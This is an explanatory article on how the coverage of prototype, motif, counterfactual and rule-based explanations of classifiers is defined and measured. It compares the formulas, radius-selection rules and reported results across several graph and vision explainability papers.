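# Coverage of prototype and motif explanations: how it is measured and what it shows

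## What does it mean for a set of examples to cover an input?

In explainable machine learning, coverage is the share of a classifier's inputs that a small set of examples accounts for. Some explanation methods list a few typical inputs, or a few recurring pieces of inputs, for each class. The list has to be short enough for a person to read, but the class may contain thousands of inputs, so a reader who sees five examples cannot tell whether they resemble most of the class or only a small part of it. Coverage is most commonly calculated as the proportion of inputs that lie within a chosen distance of at least one example, with distance measured in the classifier's internal representation.

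### Classifiers and their explanations

A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph or a molecule, to one of several classes. Neural networks do this in two stages. The early layers turn the input into a fixed-length list of numbers, called its embedding, which can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. The last part, called the head, turns that point into a score between 0 and 1 for each class, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score. In *Certified Evaluation of Model-Level Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, Saha and Bandyopadhyay (2026) write the network as f = H ∘ φ, where φ maps the input to its embedding and H, the head, maps the embedding to class scores.

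Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *XGNN*, trained a classifier of this kind on MUTAG, a standard dataset of 188 chemical compounds, each labelled by whether it causes mutations in a bacterium. Their classifier is a graph neural network, which treats a compound as a graph with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. Three layers mix each atom's numbers with those of its neighbours, and averaging over the atoms then gives one embedding of 64 numbers for the compound. Two further layers form the head, which produces the scores for "mutagenic" and "non-mutagenic". Because the head receives only the embedding, two compounds with the same embedding get the same class scores, even if their structures differ.

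A local, or instance-level, explanation identifies the parts of a single input that mattered most to its prediction, such as the atoms that pushed one compound's score towards "mutagenic". A global, or model-level, explanation describes how the classifier treats a whole class. Yuan and colleagues concede that model-level explanations are less precise. But understanding a class from instance-level explanations requires reading many of them, and Saha and Bandyopadhyay consider this unreliable as well as laborious, since what holds for one input may not hold for another.

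### Prototypes and motifs

Model-level explanations often take the form of examples. A prototype is a whole input, real or generated, that is typical of a class. In DEEL-AI's *Prototypes*, a documentation page for a software library of explanation methods, the prototype for a model that recognises dogs is the training photograph that best represents a typical dog. Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues (2023), in *Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training*, compute several prototypes per class. They embed all the training images of the class and run k-means clustering, which splits the resulting points into a set number of groups and returns the centre of each. These centres are the prototypes. Each centre is a point in embedding space, not an image, so they show the reader the training image closest to it. For the dog model, one centre might lie among close-up portraits and another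 among dogs running on grass.

A motif is a pattern within inputs, such as a few connected atoms, that the classifier supposedly relies on to predict a class. Yuan and colleagues produce motifs with a generator that builds a graph one edge at a time. They train it by reinforcement learning, rewarding graphs that get a high class score and penalizing graphs that break simple rules, for instance by giving an atom more bonds than its valency allows. For the class "mutagenic", the generator kept producing carbon rings and NO2 groups, both of which chemists already associate with mutagenic compounds. Yuan and colleagues warn that the generated graphs may not correspond to real compounds, because the valency limit was the only chemical rule they imposed.

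In *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, a survey of methods that use training data as explanations, Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023) list two advantages of real examples: they are plausible by definition, and they need no second model to produce them. For measuring coverage, however, the origin of an example makes no difference. Saha and Bandyopadhyay use the word "motif" for both prototypes and motifs, because their measures require only an object that the classifier can embed. The prototypes or motifs that together explain one class form its explanation set.

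Explanation sets are deliberately short because too many instances make an explanation hard to read, as Armgaan, Jain and colleagues (2025) note in *GnnXemplar*. They draw on exemplar theory from cognitive psychology, which holds that people categorise a new thing by comparing it with remembered instances. Their inputs are nodes in one large graph, such as accounts in a transaction network. A node qualifies as an exemplar only if enough training nodes of the same predicted class lie within a set distance of it in embedding space. Each exemplar therefore represents a group of nodes, and one can measure how much of the class these groups cover together.

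The benchmark for prototype methods in *From Confusion to Clarity* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) presupposes that the prototypes together represent the entire dataset. This assumption can easily fail. *GNNAnatomy* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out that graphs of one class may differ in structure from one subset to the next. A single pattern per class then misses part of the class. For example, if half of the compounds that a classifier labels mutagenic had no NO2 group, a list of only NO2 groups would leave that half unexplained, however well it fitted the rest.

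### Nearest distance, radius and coverage

To find out whether an explanation set covers an input, measure the distance from the input's embedding to the embedding of every member of the set. The smallest of these distances is the input's nearest distance, D. Then fix a radius r, the largest nearest distance at which an input still counts as covered. Coverage is the share of the class's inputs whose nearest distance is at most r. With x for an input and m₁, m₂ and so on for the embeddings of the examples, Saha and Bandyopadhyay define:

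D(x) = minₖ ‖φ(x) − mₖ‖

Coverage(r) = Pr( D(x) ≤ r | the classifier assigns x to the class )

The double bars mean straight-line distance. The second line is a probability over all possible inputs. Nobody has all of these inputs, so in practice one estimates the probability by taking a sample of n inputs and dividing the number with D ≤ r by n. The condition on the right selects the inputs that the classifier assigns to the class, rightly or wrongly. A photograph of a wolf that the classifier labels "dog" belongs in the count for "dog", because the explanation is about the model.

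Suppose that a classifier assigns ten inputs to a class, and that their nearest distances to the explanation set are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.4. If the set has two prototypes, the sixth input might lie 0.4 from the first and 1.2 from the second. Its nearest distance is then 0.4, and the second prototype plays no part in whether it counts. At radius 0.5 the first six inputs fall within the limit and the last four fall outside it, so coverage is 6/10, or 60%. (The choice of 0.5 is arbitrary here, and some explainers define coverage without any radius, for example through lists of nearest neighbours.)

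Each input counts as either covered or uncovered. The input at 0.6 misses narrowly and the input at 1.4 misses by a long way, but both count as uncovered. If the last input moved from 1.4 to 14, the average nearest distance would rise from 0.5 to 1.76, but coverage would stay at 60%.

With the radius fixed, adding an example can never lower coverage, because a new member may shorten an input's nearest distance but cannot lengthen it. A third prototype 0.2 away from the outlying input, and far from all the others, would raise coverage to 70%. Putting all ten inputs into the set would make every nearest distance zero and coverage 100%, but the explanation would then be as long as the class it was supposed to summarise. A coverage figure therefore means little unless the size of the set is reported with it.

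Poché and colleagues report that closeness in the input space reflects the data more than the model, so recent methods often compare inputs in a hidden layer of the network, such as the last one before the output. Armgaan and colleagues observe that the same subgraph with the same attributes rarely occurs twice in large real-world graphs, so they look for repetition in embedding space, where similar patterns form dense neighbourhoods.

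This choice can mislead the human reader. Poché and colleagues give the example of two objects that are both red and round. A person may think the colour makes them similar when the model is responding to their shape. An input can therefore lie well within the radius of a prototype for a reason that a person looking at the pair would not guess. They are also not convinced that any of the proposed spaces or weightings reflects a model's inner workings.

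### Why class score, fidelity and accuracy are no substitute

Before they measured coverage, researchers already had other ways of judging explanations. They usually judge a motif by its class score, which is the score the classifier gives the target class when the motif is the input. Yuan and colleagues define their explanation as the graph that maximises this score. In one of their tests, the classifier separated graphs that contain a cycle from graphs that do not, and the best three-node graph for "cyclic" scored 0.7544. The cyclic class contained grids, wheels and circular ladders as well as plain cycles. The score rates only the motif, so it does not show how many of these graphs lie near the motif in embedding space.

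Averaging the scores over a set doesn't help either, since ten near-copies of one good motif can have the same mean score as ten different motifs. Saha and Bandyopadhyay showed this with a synthetic dataset, MixedShapes. Each graph is a random network with small shapes attached. In one class the shapes are either stars or lollipops (a dense cluster with a tail), never both in the same graph, and in the other class they are either grids or trees. For each class they made one explanation set with a single kind of shape and another with both kinds. The mean class scores were similar, but the sets with both kinds had much higher coverage. The experiment shows that the mean class score can be about the same whether or not a type of input is missing. Because the sets were composed by hand, it doesn't show how often explainers in actual use leave one out.

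Judging a motif by its class score is also circular, because model-level explainers search for motifs with high class scores. A high score mostly shows that the search succeeded, and the motif it found may not resemble anything in the data. Lu and colleagues add that the search favours patterns from graphs that the classifier has fully learned. Graphs that it has only partly learned get lower scores, and their patterns tend to be missing from the explanation.

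Fidelity, a measure from instance-level work, is how far the prediction moves when one deletes the highlighted part of an input, or keeps that part and corrupts the rest. But a generated motif rarely occurs exactly in any input in the class, as Saha and Bandyopadhyay note, so there is usually nothing to delete. This objection is weaker against motifs that come from real inputs. Lu and colleagues describe each graph by how often small fragments of three to five nodes occur in it. They select the fragment that contributes most in a simple model trained to imitate the classifier, and evaluate it with fidelity measures. Even so, an average change in prediction doesn't show how many inputs the motif affects, because a large effect in a few graphs and a modest effect in many can produce the same mean.

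Accuracy compares the explanation with the correct one. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) includes a model-level version based on graph edit distance, which measures how many changes turn one graph into another. This version finds the smallest distance from each true motif to any motif in the explanation set, then averages these distances over the true motifs. The calculation is similar to nearest distance, with true motifs in place of inputs. However, it requires someone to supply the true motifs. Researchers can do this for synthetic data because they planted the patterns themselves, although a classifier may have learned to separate the classes by something else. Yuan and colleagues state that no ground truth exists for MUTAG.

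Measuring coverage requires the inputs, the examples and the classifier's embeddings of both. It involves computing one distance for each pair of input and example, so ten inputs and two prototypes require twenty distances. It does not require a list of true motifs or an exact match between a motif and part of an input.

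## How do definitions of coverage differ between explainers?

Researchers use "coverage" for several measures. One is based on distance in embedding space, while others use a different distance or none at all. The measures also differ in which inputs the denominator includes.

Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, reviewed 362 publications that introduce or use automatic measures of explanation quality, and sorted the measures into 41 groups. They list coverage as one of seven properties that a good explanation should have. The review has an online catalogue, hosted by DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence. Its entry on input coverage defines the measure as the fraction of inputs for which an explanation method provides a valid result:

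Coverage = (number of inputs with a valid result) / (number of inputs)

The entry deliberately leaves the meaning of "valid result" broad, because it depends on the type of explanation. One of its examples is LIME, a local method that makes many slightly altered copies of an input and fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs. If almost all the copies get the same class, there is too little contrast to fit a reliable model, and LIME has no valid result for that input. Coverage in this sense is the share of inputs for which the method produces a valid explanation. Each input gets its own explanation, whereas in an explanation set all the inputs share the same few examples.

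### Distance to a counterfactual

In the DFKI entry's definition, a set of examples covers an input if at least one of the examples lies within a fixed distance of it. The entry cites *Global Counterfactual Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* (Huang, Kosan and colleagues, 2023), which introduced this version for graph counterfactuals. Bien and Tibshirani had earlier used a similar set-cover method to choose prototypes.

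A counterfactual is a version of an input, changed so that the classifier puts it in a different class. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a classifier labels formaldehyde mutagenic. Replacing one of its hydrogen atoms with a hydroxyl group gives formic acid, which the classifier labels non-mutagenic. Unlike a prototype, a counterfactual shows what would take an input out of its class. Most counterfactual methods are local, meaning they produce a separate counterfactual for each input. GCFExplainer, Huang and colleagues' method, looks for a small set of counterfactuals that covers as many inputs as possible.

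They measure closeness by graph edit distance (GED), the fewest edits needed, where an edit adds or removes a node or an edge or changes a node's label. Since large graphs tend to need more edits, they divide by the combined size of the two graphs, where |V| is the number of nodes and |E| the number of edges:

d(G₁, G₂) = GED(G₁, G₂) / (|V₁| + |V₂| + |E₁| + |E₂|)

Formaldehyde can become formic acid in three edits: relabeling one hydrogen as oxygen, adding a new hydrogen, and bonding the two atoms. Together, the two molecules have nine atoms and seven bonds, so the distance is 3/16, or about 0.19. Three edits give a much smaller distance between larger molecules, such as about 0.025 for two average-sized molecules in the Mutagenicity dataset, which have about 30 atoms and 31 bonds each.

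Three measures then describe a set ℂ of counterfactuals. 𝔾 is the set of inputs that the classifier assigns to the undesired class, such as "mutagenic", and θ is the distance threshold:

coverage(ℂ) = |{G ∈ 𝔾 : min d(G, C) over C in ℂ ≤ θ}| / |𝔾|

cost(ℂ) = mean or median, over G in 𝔾, of min d(G, C) over C in ℂ

size(ℂ) = |ℂ|

The coverage formula has the same form as Coverage(r), with θ in place of the radius, but its examples belong to the opposite class from the inputs they cover. The distance also depends only on atoms and bonds, so two molecules one edit apart count as close even if their embeddings in the classifier are far apart. Results that rely on embedding distances, such as Saha and Bandyopadhyay's certificate, therefore do not apply to this version.

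Huang and colleagues fix the size of the set and maximise coverage. They leave cost out of the objective because θ already limits it, and raising that limit brings more inputs into range. At θ = 0.1, formic acid would not cover formaldehyde, because the cost would be 0.19, but two average-sized molecules from Mutagenicity could differ by about twelve edits and still be within the limit.

GCFExplainer searches for candidate counterfactuals by walking from graph to graph, one edit at a time, starting from the inputs. At each step it is more likely to move to a graph that the classifier confidently assigns to the desired class and that covers many inputs, or that covers inputs the current candidates miss. It is also more likely to return to counterfactuals it has visited often, so a few heavily visited graphs come to represent each region. It occasionally jumps back to an input, usually one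 with few counterfactuals nearby. It then builds the explanation from the most visited graphs, repeatedly adding the one that covers the most uncovered inputs.

Huang and colleagues compared ten-graph explanations on four datasets at θ = 0.1. As one baseline, they used real graphs from the desired class. Two others came from the local explainers RCExplainer and CFF, whose many counterfactuals they reduced to ten by the same selection step. The table gives the coverage of each:

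| Dataset | Real graphs | RCExplainer | CFF | GCFExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCI1 (molecules) | 16.54% | 15.22% | 17.61% | 27.85% |
| Mutagenicity (molecules) | 28.96% | 31.99% | 30.43% | 37.08% |
| AIDS (molecules) | 0.41% | 8.96% | 3.39% | 14.66% |
| Proteins | 8.47% | 8.74% | 3.83% | 10.93% |

GCFExplainer had the highest coverage on all four datasets. Huang and colleagues report a 46.9% gain over RCExplainer, which matches the average of the relative gains on the individual datasets. These range from 16% on Mutagenicity to 83% on NCI1. In absolute terms, the lead is about 2 to 13 percentage points.

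Real graphs did worst on the AIDS dataset, where ten compounds active against HIV covered almost none of the inactive ones. This is probably because a generated graph can lie just past the point where the classification changes, while a real compound from the other class may be many edits away. Low coverage therefore doesn't show that real graphs are bad examples of their own class.

Even GCFExplainer left 63% of the Mutagenicity inputs uncovered, but many of these were only just outside the threshold. The median distance from an input to the nearest of the ten graphs was 0.1135, so raising θ from 0.1 to 0.1135 would have raised coverage from 37% to 50% without changing the explanation. On Proteins the median distance was 0.1856, so θ would have had to rise much further to cover half of the inputs. All these distances are estimates, because exact graph edit distance takes too much computation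 and Huang and colleagues approximated it with a neural network.

In a GCFExplainer case study of four similar inactive molecules from the AIDS dataset, local explainers found counterfactuals only two edits from each molecule. However, each counterfactual removed different bonds, and none was close to the other molecules. A single graph from GCFExplainer was within four edits of all four. The molecules were ketones or ethers and the covering graph contained an aldehyde group, so it represented one general change instead of four unrelated ones.

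In *GCFX*, Hu and Liu (2026) keep this definition of coverage but write the threshold as δ. They replace the random walk with a neural network that learns to generate counterfactuals, then select a final set by coverage gain as before. On Mutagenicity, their method covered 59.83% of the inputs, compared with 53.27% for GCFExplainer. On AIDS, it covered 31.94%, compared with 27.28% for GCFExplainer.

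GCFExplainer's figures in this comparison are far above the 37.08% and 14.66% that Huang and colleagues reported for the same datasets. The formula is the same, but Hu and Liu used 50 graphs instead of ten, trained a different classifier, and did not report a value for δ. The increase therefore cannot be attributed to any one of these differences.

Hu and Liu also found that most of GCFExplainer's random edits to molecules broke the rules of valency, for example by giving a fluorine atom four bonds. Such graphs count towards coverage just as real molecules do. Huang and colleagues note that users can rule out impossible graphs by restricting the explainer's search, but the coverage formula itself doesn't exclude them.

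### Counting any change of class

Zheng, He and Li (2026), in *Towards Global Counterfactual-Based Self-Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, drop the distance limit altogether. The explanation set of their method, GCSGNN, contains edits instead of graphs. Each edit specifies a few positions in the embedding and the new values to put there. After applying an edit to an input's embedding, the method decodes the result into a new graph and classifies that graph. An input counts as covered if at least one edit moves it to the desired class:

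coverage(S) = |{G ∈ 𝔾₀ : φ(Ĝₛ) = 1 for some s in S}| / |𝔾₀|

Here S is the set of edits, 𝔾₀ is the set of inputs in the undesired class, Ĝₛ is the graph produced by applying edit s to G, and φ is the classifier, which outputs 1 for the desired class. An edit that leaves nothing of the original graph counts as much as one that changes a single bond. Zheng and colleagues report the amount of change separately as "proximity", the squared difference between the features and connections of the original graph and those of the edited graph. Lower values are better.

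Zheng and colleagues' results on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, show why coverage needs to be reported with proximity, which measures the size of the edits. They turned the images into graphs of neighbouring pixels and tried to change each 0 so that the classifier labelled it a 1. GNNExplainer, a local method that they adapted to produce counterfactuals, had a coverage of 98.49%, and GCSGNN had 97.80%. But GNNExplainer's average proximity was 98.13, against 42.63 for GCSGNN, so its edits were more than twice as large. In the paper's examples, GNNExplainer scattered pixels over the image, and the result resembled neither the original 0 nor a 1. GCSGNN drew a vertical stroke through wide zeros and removed most of the loop from narrow ones. If coverage had counted only edits below a size limit between the two averages, GCSGNN would probably have ranked higher.

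The two percentages also describe different kinds of explanation. GNNExplainer makes a new edit for every image, so its 98.49% is a success rate, as with LIME. GCSGNN has to reuse a few edits across all the images, which is harder but gives the reader far fewer edits to examine.

Without a fixed set of distances, coverage can also fall as the number of edits grows. On the molecular dataset BZR_MD, Zheng and colleagues varied the number of edits from two to five and found the highest coverage with two. Adding edits to an existing set could not have lowered coverage, but they trained the classifier and the edits together, so each set size had its own model and the larger sets did not contain the smaller ones.

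### Exact matches

A third approach is to count how often exactly the same explanation recurs. Lu, Mills and colleagues (2024), in *GOAt*, present a local explainer that calculates how much each edge of a graph contributes to the classifier's output and highlights the most important edges. They want it to highlight the same motif in similar graphs, and they call this property stability. To measure it, they rank the highlighted subgraphs by how many data samples each one explains, and add up the counts for the first k:

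stability = (N₁ + N₂ + … + Nₖ) / N

N₁ is the number of samples that the most common explanation accounts for, N₂ is the number for the next most common, and N is the total number of samples. Because each sample has one highlighted subgraph, no sample is counted twice in the sum.

In BA-2Motifs, a synthetic dataset, the graphs of one class contain a small "house" of connected nodes. Three explanations from GOAt covered all the samples of that class, while the explainers it was compared with needed more. Such a result depends on the denominator, N. If N included both classes of a balanced dataset, even a perfect explanation of one class could not score above 50%.

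Exact matching needs no radius, but it treats even a slightly different explanation as new, such as a house with one extra edge. Armgaan and colleagues observed that exact repeats are rare in large real graphs, so this count will probably often be low outside synthetic data. A low count may mean that the explainer is inconsistent, or only that the inputs vary in small ways.

*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) applies exact matching to concepts such as "harbour" or "forest", represented as directions in a vision model's embedding space. An abductive explanation of an image is a minimal set of concepts that preserves the prediction when all the others are erased. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set whose erasure changes the prediction. A set is minimal if no concept can be left out of it. For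 one correctly classified ship, "harbour" alone was enough to preserve the prediction. Each concept also has a sign, which records whether it is positively or negatively present in the image.

Canizales and colleagues then take a group of images on which the model behaves alike, such as correctly classified deer or trucks that it mistakes for something else. For every explanation X they count the matching images:

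h(X) = number of images in the group that have X, with the same signs, among their explanations

The paper uses Maximum Coverage@K to measure whether a small number of explanations (K) can cover most of the group. According to the paper's summary of its results, a few short explanations account for a large majority of the images.

This exact matching is more lenient than GOAt's, because an image can have many explanations and needs only one match. For correctly classified cars, one combination of methods found about 548 abductive explanations per image on average. The counts h(X) therefore include many of the same images. Coverage by several explanations has to count each image once, so it can't be calculated by adding these counts, as the stability formula does.

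The measure is even more lenient because Canizales and colleagues exclude some images from the denominator. They keep only the images for which at least the trivial explanation, which contains every concept in the vocabulary, works under each erasure method they use. Some images fail this test because the erasure procedure can change the prediction before it has erased anything. Under the general definition in the DFKI catalogue, those images would count as inputs without a valid result and lower the coverage.

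### Prediction error in place of distance

An explanation set can also consist of simple models. Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025), in *EXPLAINREDUCE*, start from a large collection of local explanations, each a simple model, such as a linear formula, that imitates the original model around one input. They reduce the collection to a small "proxy set". An input counts as covered if at least one model in this set reproduces the original model's output closely enough:

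C(S, ε) = |{j : min ℓ(gᵢ(xⱼ), ŷⱼ) over i in S ≤ ε}| / n

In this formula, gᵢ is a simple model from the set S, xⱼ is an input, ŷⱼ is the original model's output for that input, ℓ is a measure of error, ε is the largest acceptable error, and n is the number of inputs in the dataset. The denominator is not limited to one class, and the measure also works for models that predict a number instead of a class.

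Suppose a model estimates house prices and ε is €10,000. A linear formula fitted to small flats may happen to come within €8,000 of the model's estimate for a large villa. The villa then counts as covered, although it has little in common with a small flat. Seppäläinen and colleagues describe an older method, by Li and colleagues, that would count the villa only if it lay within a given radius of the flat. They consider it an advantage to avoid such a radius, because a good distance measure is hard to construct for data such as images and molecules.

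Error tolerance measures coverage directly against the model's output, which a distance in input or embedding space doesn't do by itself. Its usefulness depends on the choice of ℓ. If ℓ checked only the predicted class, a formula that always returned "mutagenic" would cover every compound the classifier labels mutagenic without explaining anything about them. Comparing class scores would be a stricter test.

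Coverage also doesn't measure how far below ε an error lies. Seppäläinen and colleagues therefore offer two other ways to choose the proxy set, one that minimises the average error and one that balances this error against coverage. They report that for many problems as few as five simple models can approximate the original faithfully.

### Nodes and rules

View-based graph explanations apply coverage to nodes instead of whole inputs. They select an important subgraph from each input and summarise these subgraphs with a few patterns. A node counts as covered if it belongs to an occurrence of at least one pattern:

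node coverage = (nodes that belong to an occurrence of a pattern) / (nodes in the selected subgraphs)

Suppose that ten compounds each have a selected subgraph of five atoms, making 50 atoms in total. Patterns that match four atoms in every subgraph cover 40 of the 50, or 80%, and partly explain every compound. Patterns that match eight subgraphs completely and the other two not at all also cover 80%, but they leave two compounds with no explanation. Node coverage is the same in both cases, so it can't be converted into a share of inputs without further information.

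For explanations made of if-then rules, the DFKI entry describes coverage as the number of instances that at least one rule captures. Dividing by the number of instances turns it into a share:

rule coverage = |{x : the condition of at least one rule holds for x}| / (number of instances)

The entry cites work on decision sets, which are collections of independent if-then rules, and on Anchors, which explains a prediction with a rule meant to keep the prediction the same wherever its condition holds. Measuring coverage for these rules doesn't require a distance, because a condition either holds or doesn't. The rule "if a compound contains an NO2 group, it is mutagenic" covers every compound with that group, including any harmless ones. A stricter variant in the catalogue counts only rules associated with the correct class, so the harmless compounds would no longer count and the same rule would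 have lower coverage.

### Comparing figures across definitions

The definitions differ in several respects at once:

| Measure | What the set contains | What counts as accounted for | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding radius | Prototypes or motifs | An input within r of an example | Inputs that the classifier assigns to the class |
| GCFExplainer, GCFX | Counterfactual graphs | An input within a normalised edit distance of θ or δ | Inputs that the classifier assigns to the class being explained |
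| GCSGNN | Edits to the embedding | An input that some edit moves to the other class | Inputs that the classifier assigns to the undesired class |
| GOAt stability | Highlighted subgraphs | A sample whose explanation is among the k most common | All data samples |
| Concept explanations | Signed sets of concepts | An image that has one of the chosen sets among its explanations | Images in the group for which the trivial explanation works |
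| ExplainReduce | Simple models | An input whose output some model reproduces within ε | All inputs in the dataset |
| View-based explanations | Graph patterns | A node in an occurrence of a pattern | Nodes in the selected subgraphs |
| Rule coverage | If-then rules | An instance for which some condition holds | All instances |

Coverage figures from different rows cannot be ranked against each other. GCSGNN's higher coverage (97.80% on MNIST) does not show that its explanation is better than GCFExplainer's (37.08% on Mutagenicity), because GCSGNN's coverage is measured with no limit on the size of the change, while GCFExplainer's is measured with a limit of about twelve edits to an average molecule.

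Published coverage figures for a single explainer also vary widely. On AIDS, GCFExplainer's coverage is 14.66% according to Huang and colleagues, 27.28% according to Hu and Liu, and 2.82% according to Zheng and colleagues. The first two use the same formula with different set sizes and classifiers. Zheng and colleagues use their own classifier and their own count, which has no distance limit. Having no limit should by itself raise the figure, yet theirs is the lowest of the three.

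## How is the radius chosen, and how much depends on it?

The radius of 0.5 in the ten-input example was arbitrary. With the same prototypes and distances, coverage is 30% at radius 0.25, 60% at 0.5 and 90% at 1.0. Most rules for choosing a radius come from active learning, where the task is to pick a few examples for people to label so that a classifier trained on them does well. These examples have to represent the unlabelled data, much as prototypes have to represent a class.

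### The coverage curve

The coverage curve plots coverage against radius. It never falls, and it steps up at each input's nearest distance. In the example, two inputs have a nearest distance of 0.1, so the curve reaches 20% at that radius. It then reaches 30% at 0.2, 50% at 0.3 and 60% at 0.4, stays flat until 0.6, and reaches 100% at 1.4.

The coverage curve gives the share of nearest distances at or below each radius, so it is the cumulative distribution function of those distances. Saha and Bandyopadhyay use it in this form in their proofs.

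The steeper the coverage curve is near the chosen radius, the more the result depends on that choice. Any radius from 0.4 to just below 0.6 gives 60% coverage, so small changes to a radius of 0.5 make no difference. Lowering the radius from 0.3 to 0.29, however, reduces coverage from 50% to 30%.

The curve also includes information that a single coverage figure leaves out. Each input lowers the curve by 10 percentage points until the radius reaches that input's nearest distance, so the area between the curve and the 100% line equals the average nearest distance, which is 0.5 here. If the last input's nearest distance were 14 instead of 1.4, coverage at a radius of 0.5 would be the same, but the curve would stay at 90% until the radius reached 14.

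### Fixed thresholds and quantiles

The simplest rule is to choose one radius in advance and use it for every explanation, as Huang and colleagues did with their edit-distance threshold of 0.1. The radius isn't optimised, but it is easy to report and no explainer can influence it. The rule fails when embedding spaces have different distance scales, because the same radius is then strict in one space and lenient in another.

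The radius can differ widely even between similar datasets. In *DCoM*, Mishal and Weinshall (2024) list the starting radii for their active-learning method on several image datasets, all set by the purity rule described below. The radius was 0.4 for SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and 0.75 for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). For CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, it ranged from 0.5 to 0.65 depending on which network produced the embeddings. By this rule, a fixed threshold of 0.6 would be too large for SVHN and too small for CIFAR-10. Saha and Bandyopadhyay avoid a fixed number by calculating the radius from the classifier's head as 1/(2L), where L is the upper limit on how fast a class score can change with distance.

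Another way to adapt the radius to the scale of the data is to set it to a quantile, such as the 10th percentile, of the distances between all pairs of inputs in the class. If all the distances double, so does the radius. This rule doesn't optimise anything about the explanation either, but the radius is the same for every explanation set, so the sets can still differ in coverage.

Setting the radius to a fixed quantile of the pairwise distances within a class fails because that distance depends on how the class is structured. Suppose a class consists of equally large, tight clusters that lie far apart. With two clusters, about half of all pairs lie within a cluster, so the 10% quantile is a short distance. With 20 clusters, only about 5% of pairs do, so the 10% quantile is a distance between clusters. A prototype in one cluster can then cover inputs in another, and coverage will look high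 even though most clusters have no prototype.

### The purity rule

Yehuda, Dekel and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning Through a Covering Lens*, choose the radius by asking how far one can go from a point before meeting a different class. Their method, ProbCover, fixes a radius and then looks for the examples that cover the most data. They call the ball of radius r around a point pure if every point inside it has the same label as the centre. The purity of a radius is the share of points whose balls are pure:

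purity(r) = Pr( every point within r of x has the same label as x )

Purity can only fall as the radius grows, while coverage can only rise. Yehuda and colleagues show why both matter with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest labelled example. Its error rate has an upper limit:

error ≤ (1 − coverage) + (1 − purity)

An input that this classifier gets wrong may lie outside the radius of every labelled example. The first term includes all such inputs. Otherwise, the input's closest example is within r and has a different label, so the ball around the input is not pure. The second term includes those inputs. With coverage of 60% and purity of 95%, the error is at most 45%. If a larger radius raised coverage to 90% but lowered purity to 50%, the limit would rise to 60%.

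Computing purity requires labels, which active learning doesn't have at the start. Yehuda and colleagues therefore use clusters in place of classes:

1. Embed the data with a network trained without labels.
2. Split the embeddings by k-means into as many clusters as there are classes, and treat each point's cluster as its label.
3. For each candidate radius, count the balls that contain points from only one cluster.
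4. Take the largest radius at which at least 95% of the balls are pure.

The rule gives the most coverage possible at an accepted level of impurity. The 95% is also a choice, but Yehuda and colleagues consider it easier to set than the radius, and they use the same value for every dataset.

The accuracy of the estimated radius depends on the clusters. If k-means splits one class in two, balls along the split count as impure and the radius is too small. If it merges two classes, the radius may be too large. The estimate also depends on which points are used. With the clusters held fixed, an extra data point can make a pure ball impure but never the reverse, so a denser sample tends to give a smaller radius. When Mishal and Weinshall tried a shortcut that checks purity only at the densest points, the radius stayed the same on three datasets and changed by 0.05 on three others. On SVHN it changed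 by 0.15, which is large compared with a radius of 0.4.

The best radius also depends on how many examples there are. Yehuda and colleagues varied both on CIFAR-10 and found that smaller radii worked better as the number of labelled examples grew. A radius that suits three prototypes may therefore be too large for thirty.

For an explanation set, the clustering step is unnecessary because the classifier has already assigned every input to a class. But purity only rules out balls that mix classes. In the MixedShapes data, graphs with stars and graphs with lollipops belong to one class, so a ball that contains both is pure. If the classifier places that class far from the other one, the rule could select a radius at which a single star also covers the lollipop graphs. Coverage would then be high even though the explanation leaves out half of the class's patterns.

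### A separate radius for each example

A single radius treats an example deep inside its class the same as one near the border with another class. Mishal and Weinshall's DCoM instead gives each labelled example its own radius. The method starts with the radius from the purity rule. After each round of labelling, it trains a classifier and uses the predictions as labels for the rest of the data. For each new example, it then searches for the largest ball in which the share of points with the example's label exceeds a threshold:

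threshold = 0.2 × coverage + 0.4

Coverage here means the share of the data covered by the examples labelled in earlier rounds. If they cover half of the data, the threshold is 0.5. The threshold rises with coverage, so the method accepts mixed balls early on and becomes stricter later. To find the example closest to an input, DCoM divides the input's distance to each example by that example's radius. The input is covered if the smallest ratio is at most 1.

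This rule is meant to keep each ball as large as its surroundings allow, but its purity requirement is much looser than ProbCover's. Even at full coverage the threshold is only 0.6, so up to 40% of the points in a ball can have other labels. The search also relies on the share of matching labels falling steadily as the ball grows. If the share falls when the ball takes in a small group from another class, then rises when it reaches a larger group from its own class, the search can stop at the wrong radius.

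On CIFAR-100 with 5,000 labels, a network trained on DCoM's examples classified 36.95% of the test images correctly, compared with 34.64% for one trained on ProbCover's. The difference can't be credited to the radii alone, because DCoM also favours images that the current classifier is uncertain about.

Separate radii make explanation sets harder to compare. A set can have higher coverage because its examples represent the class better, or because they lie where the rule allows large balls. Readers would need the radii as well as the coverage to distinguish these cases.

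### Radii from neighbour counts

The number of inputs near a point can also determine the radius. DataEval's *Coverage*, a documentation page for a software library that checks datasets, describes a test for images with too few similar images around them. Its example is a dataset with many images of cows but only one or two of cows on beaches. For each image, the test finds the smallest ball around it that contains 30 images. A large ball means the image lies in a sparse region. An image counts as uncovered if its ball's radius exceeds a preset value or is among the largest x% in the dataset. The page describes the cut-off as arbitrary.

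This test measures how well a dataset covers itself, without an explanation set. Using neighbour counts to set the radii of prototypes would cap their coverage. If each prototype's ball extends to its 20th-nearest input, five prototypes can cover at most 100 inputs, or 10% of a class of 1,000, however well the prototypes are chosen.

The option that marks the largest x% as uncovered has a more basic problem, which is that the user sets the coverage percentage and the data don't affect it. The reference page for DataEval's *coverage* function lists this option, called "adaptive", as the default. The user specifies the share of images to treat as uncovered, which is 0.01 unless they change it. At that setting, coverage is 99% for every dataset, whether its images are nearly identical or unrelated.

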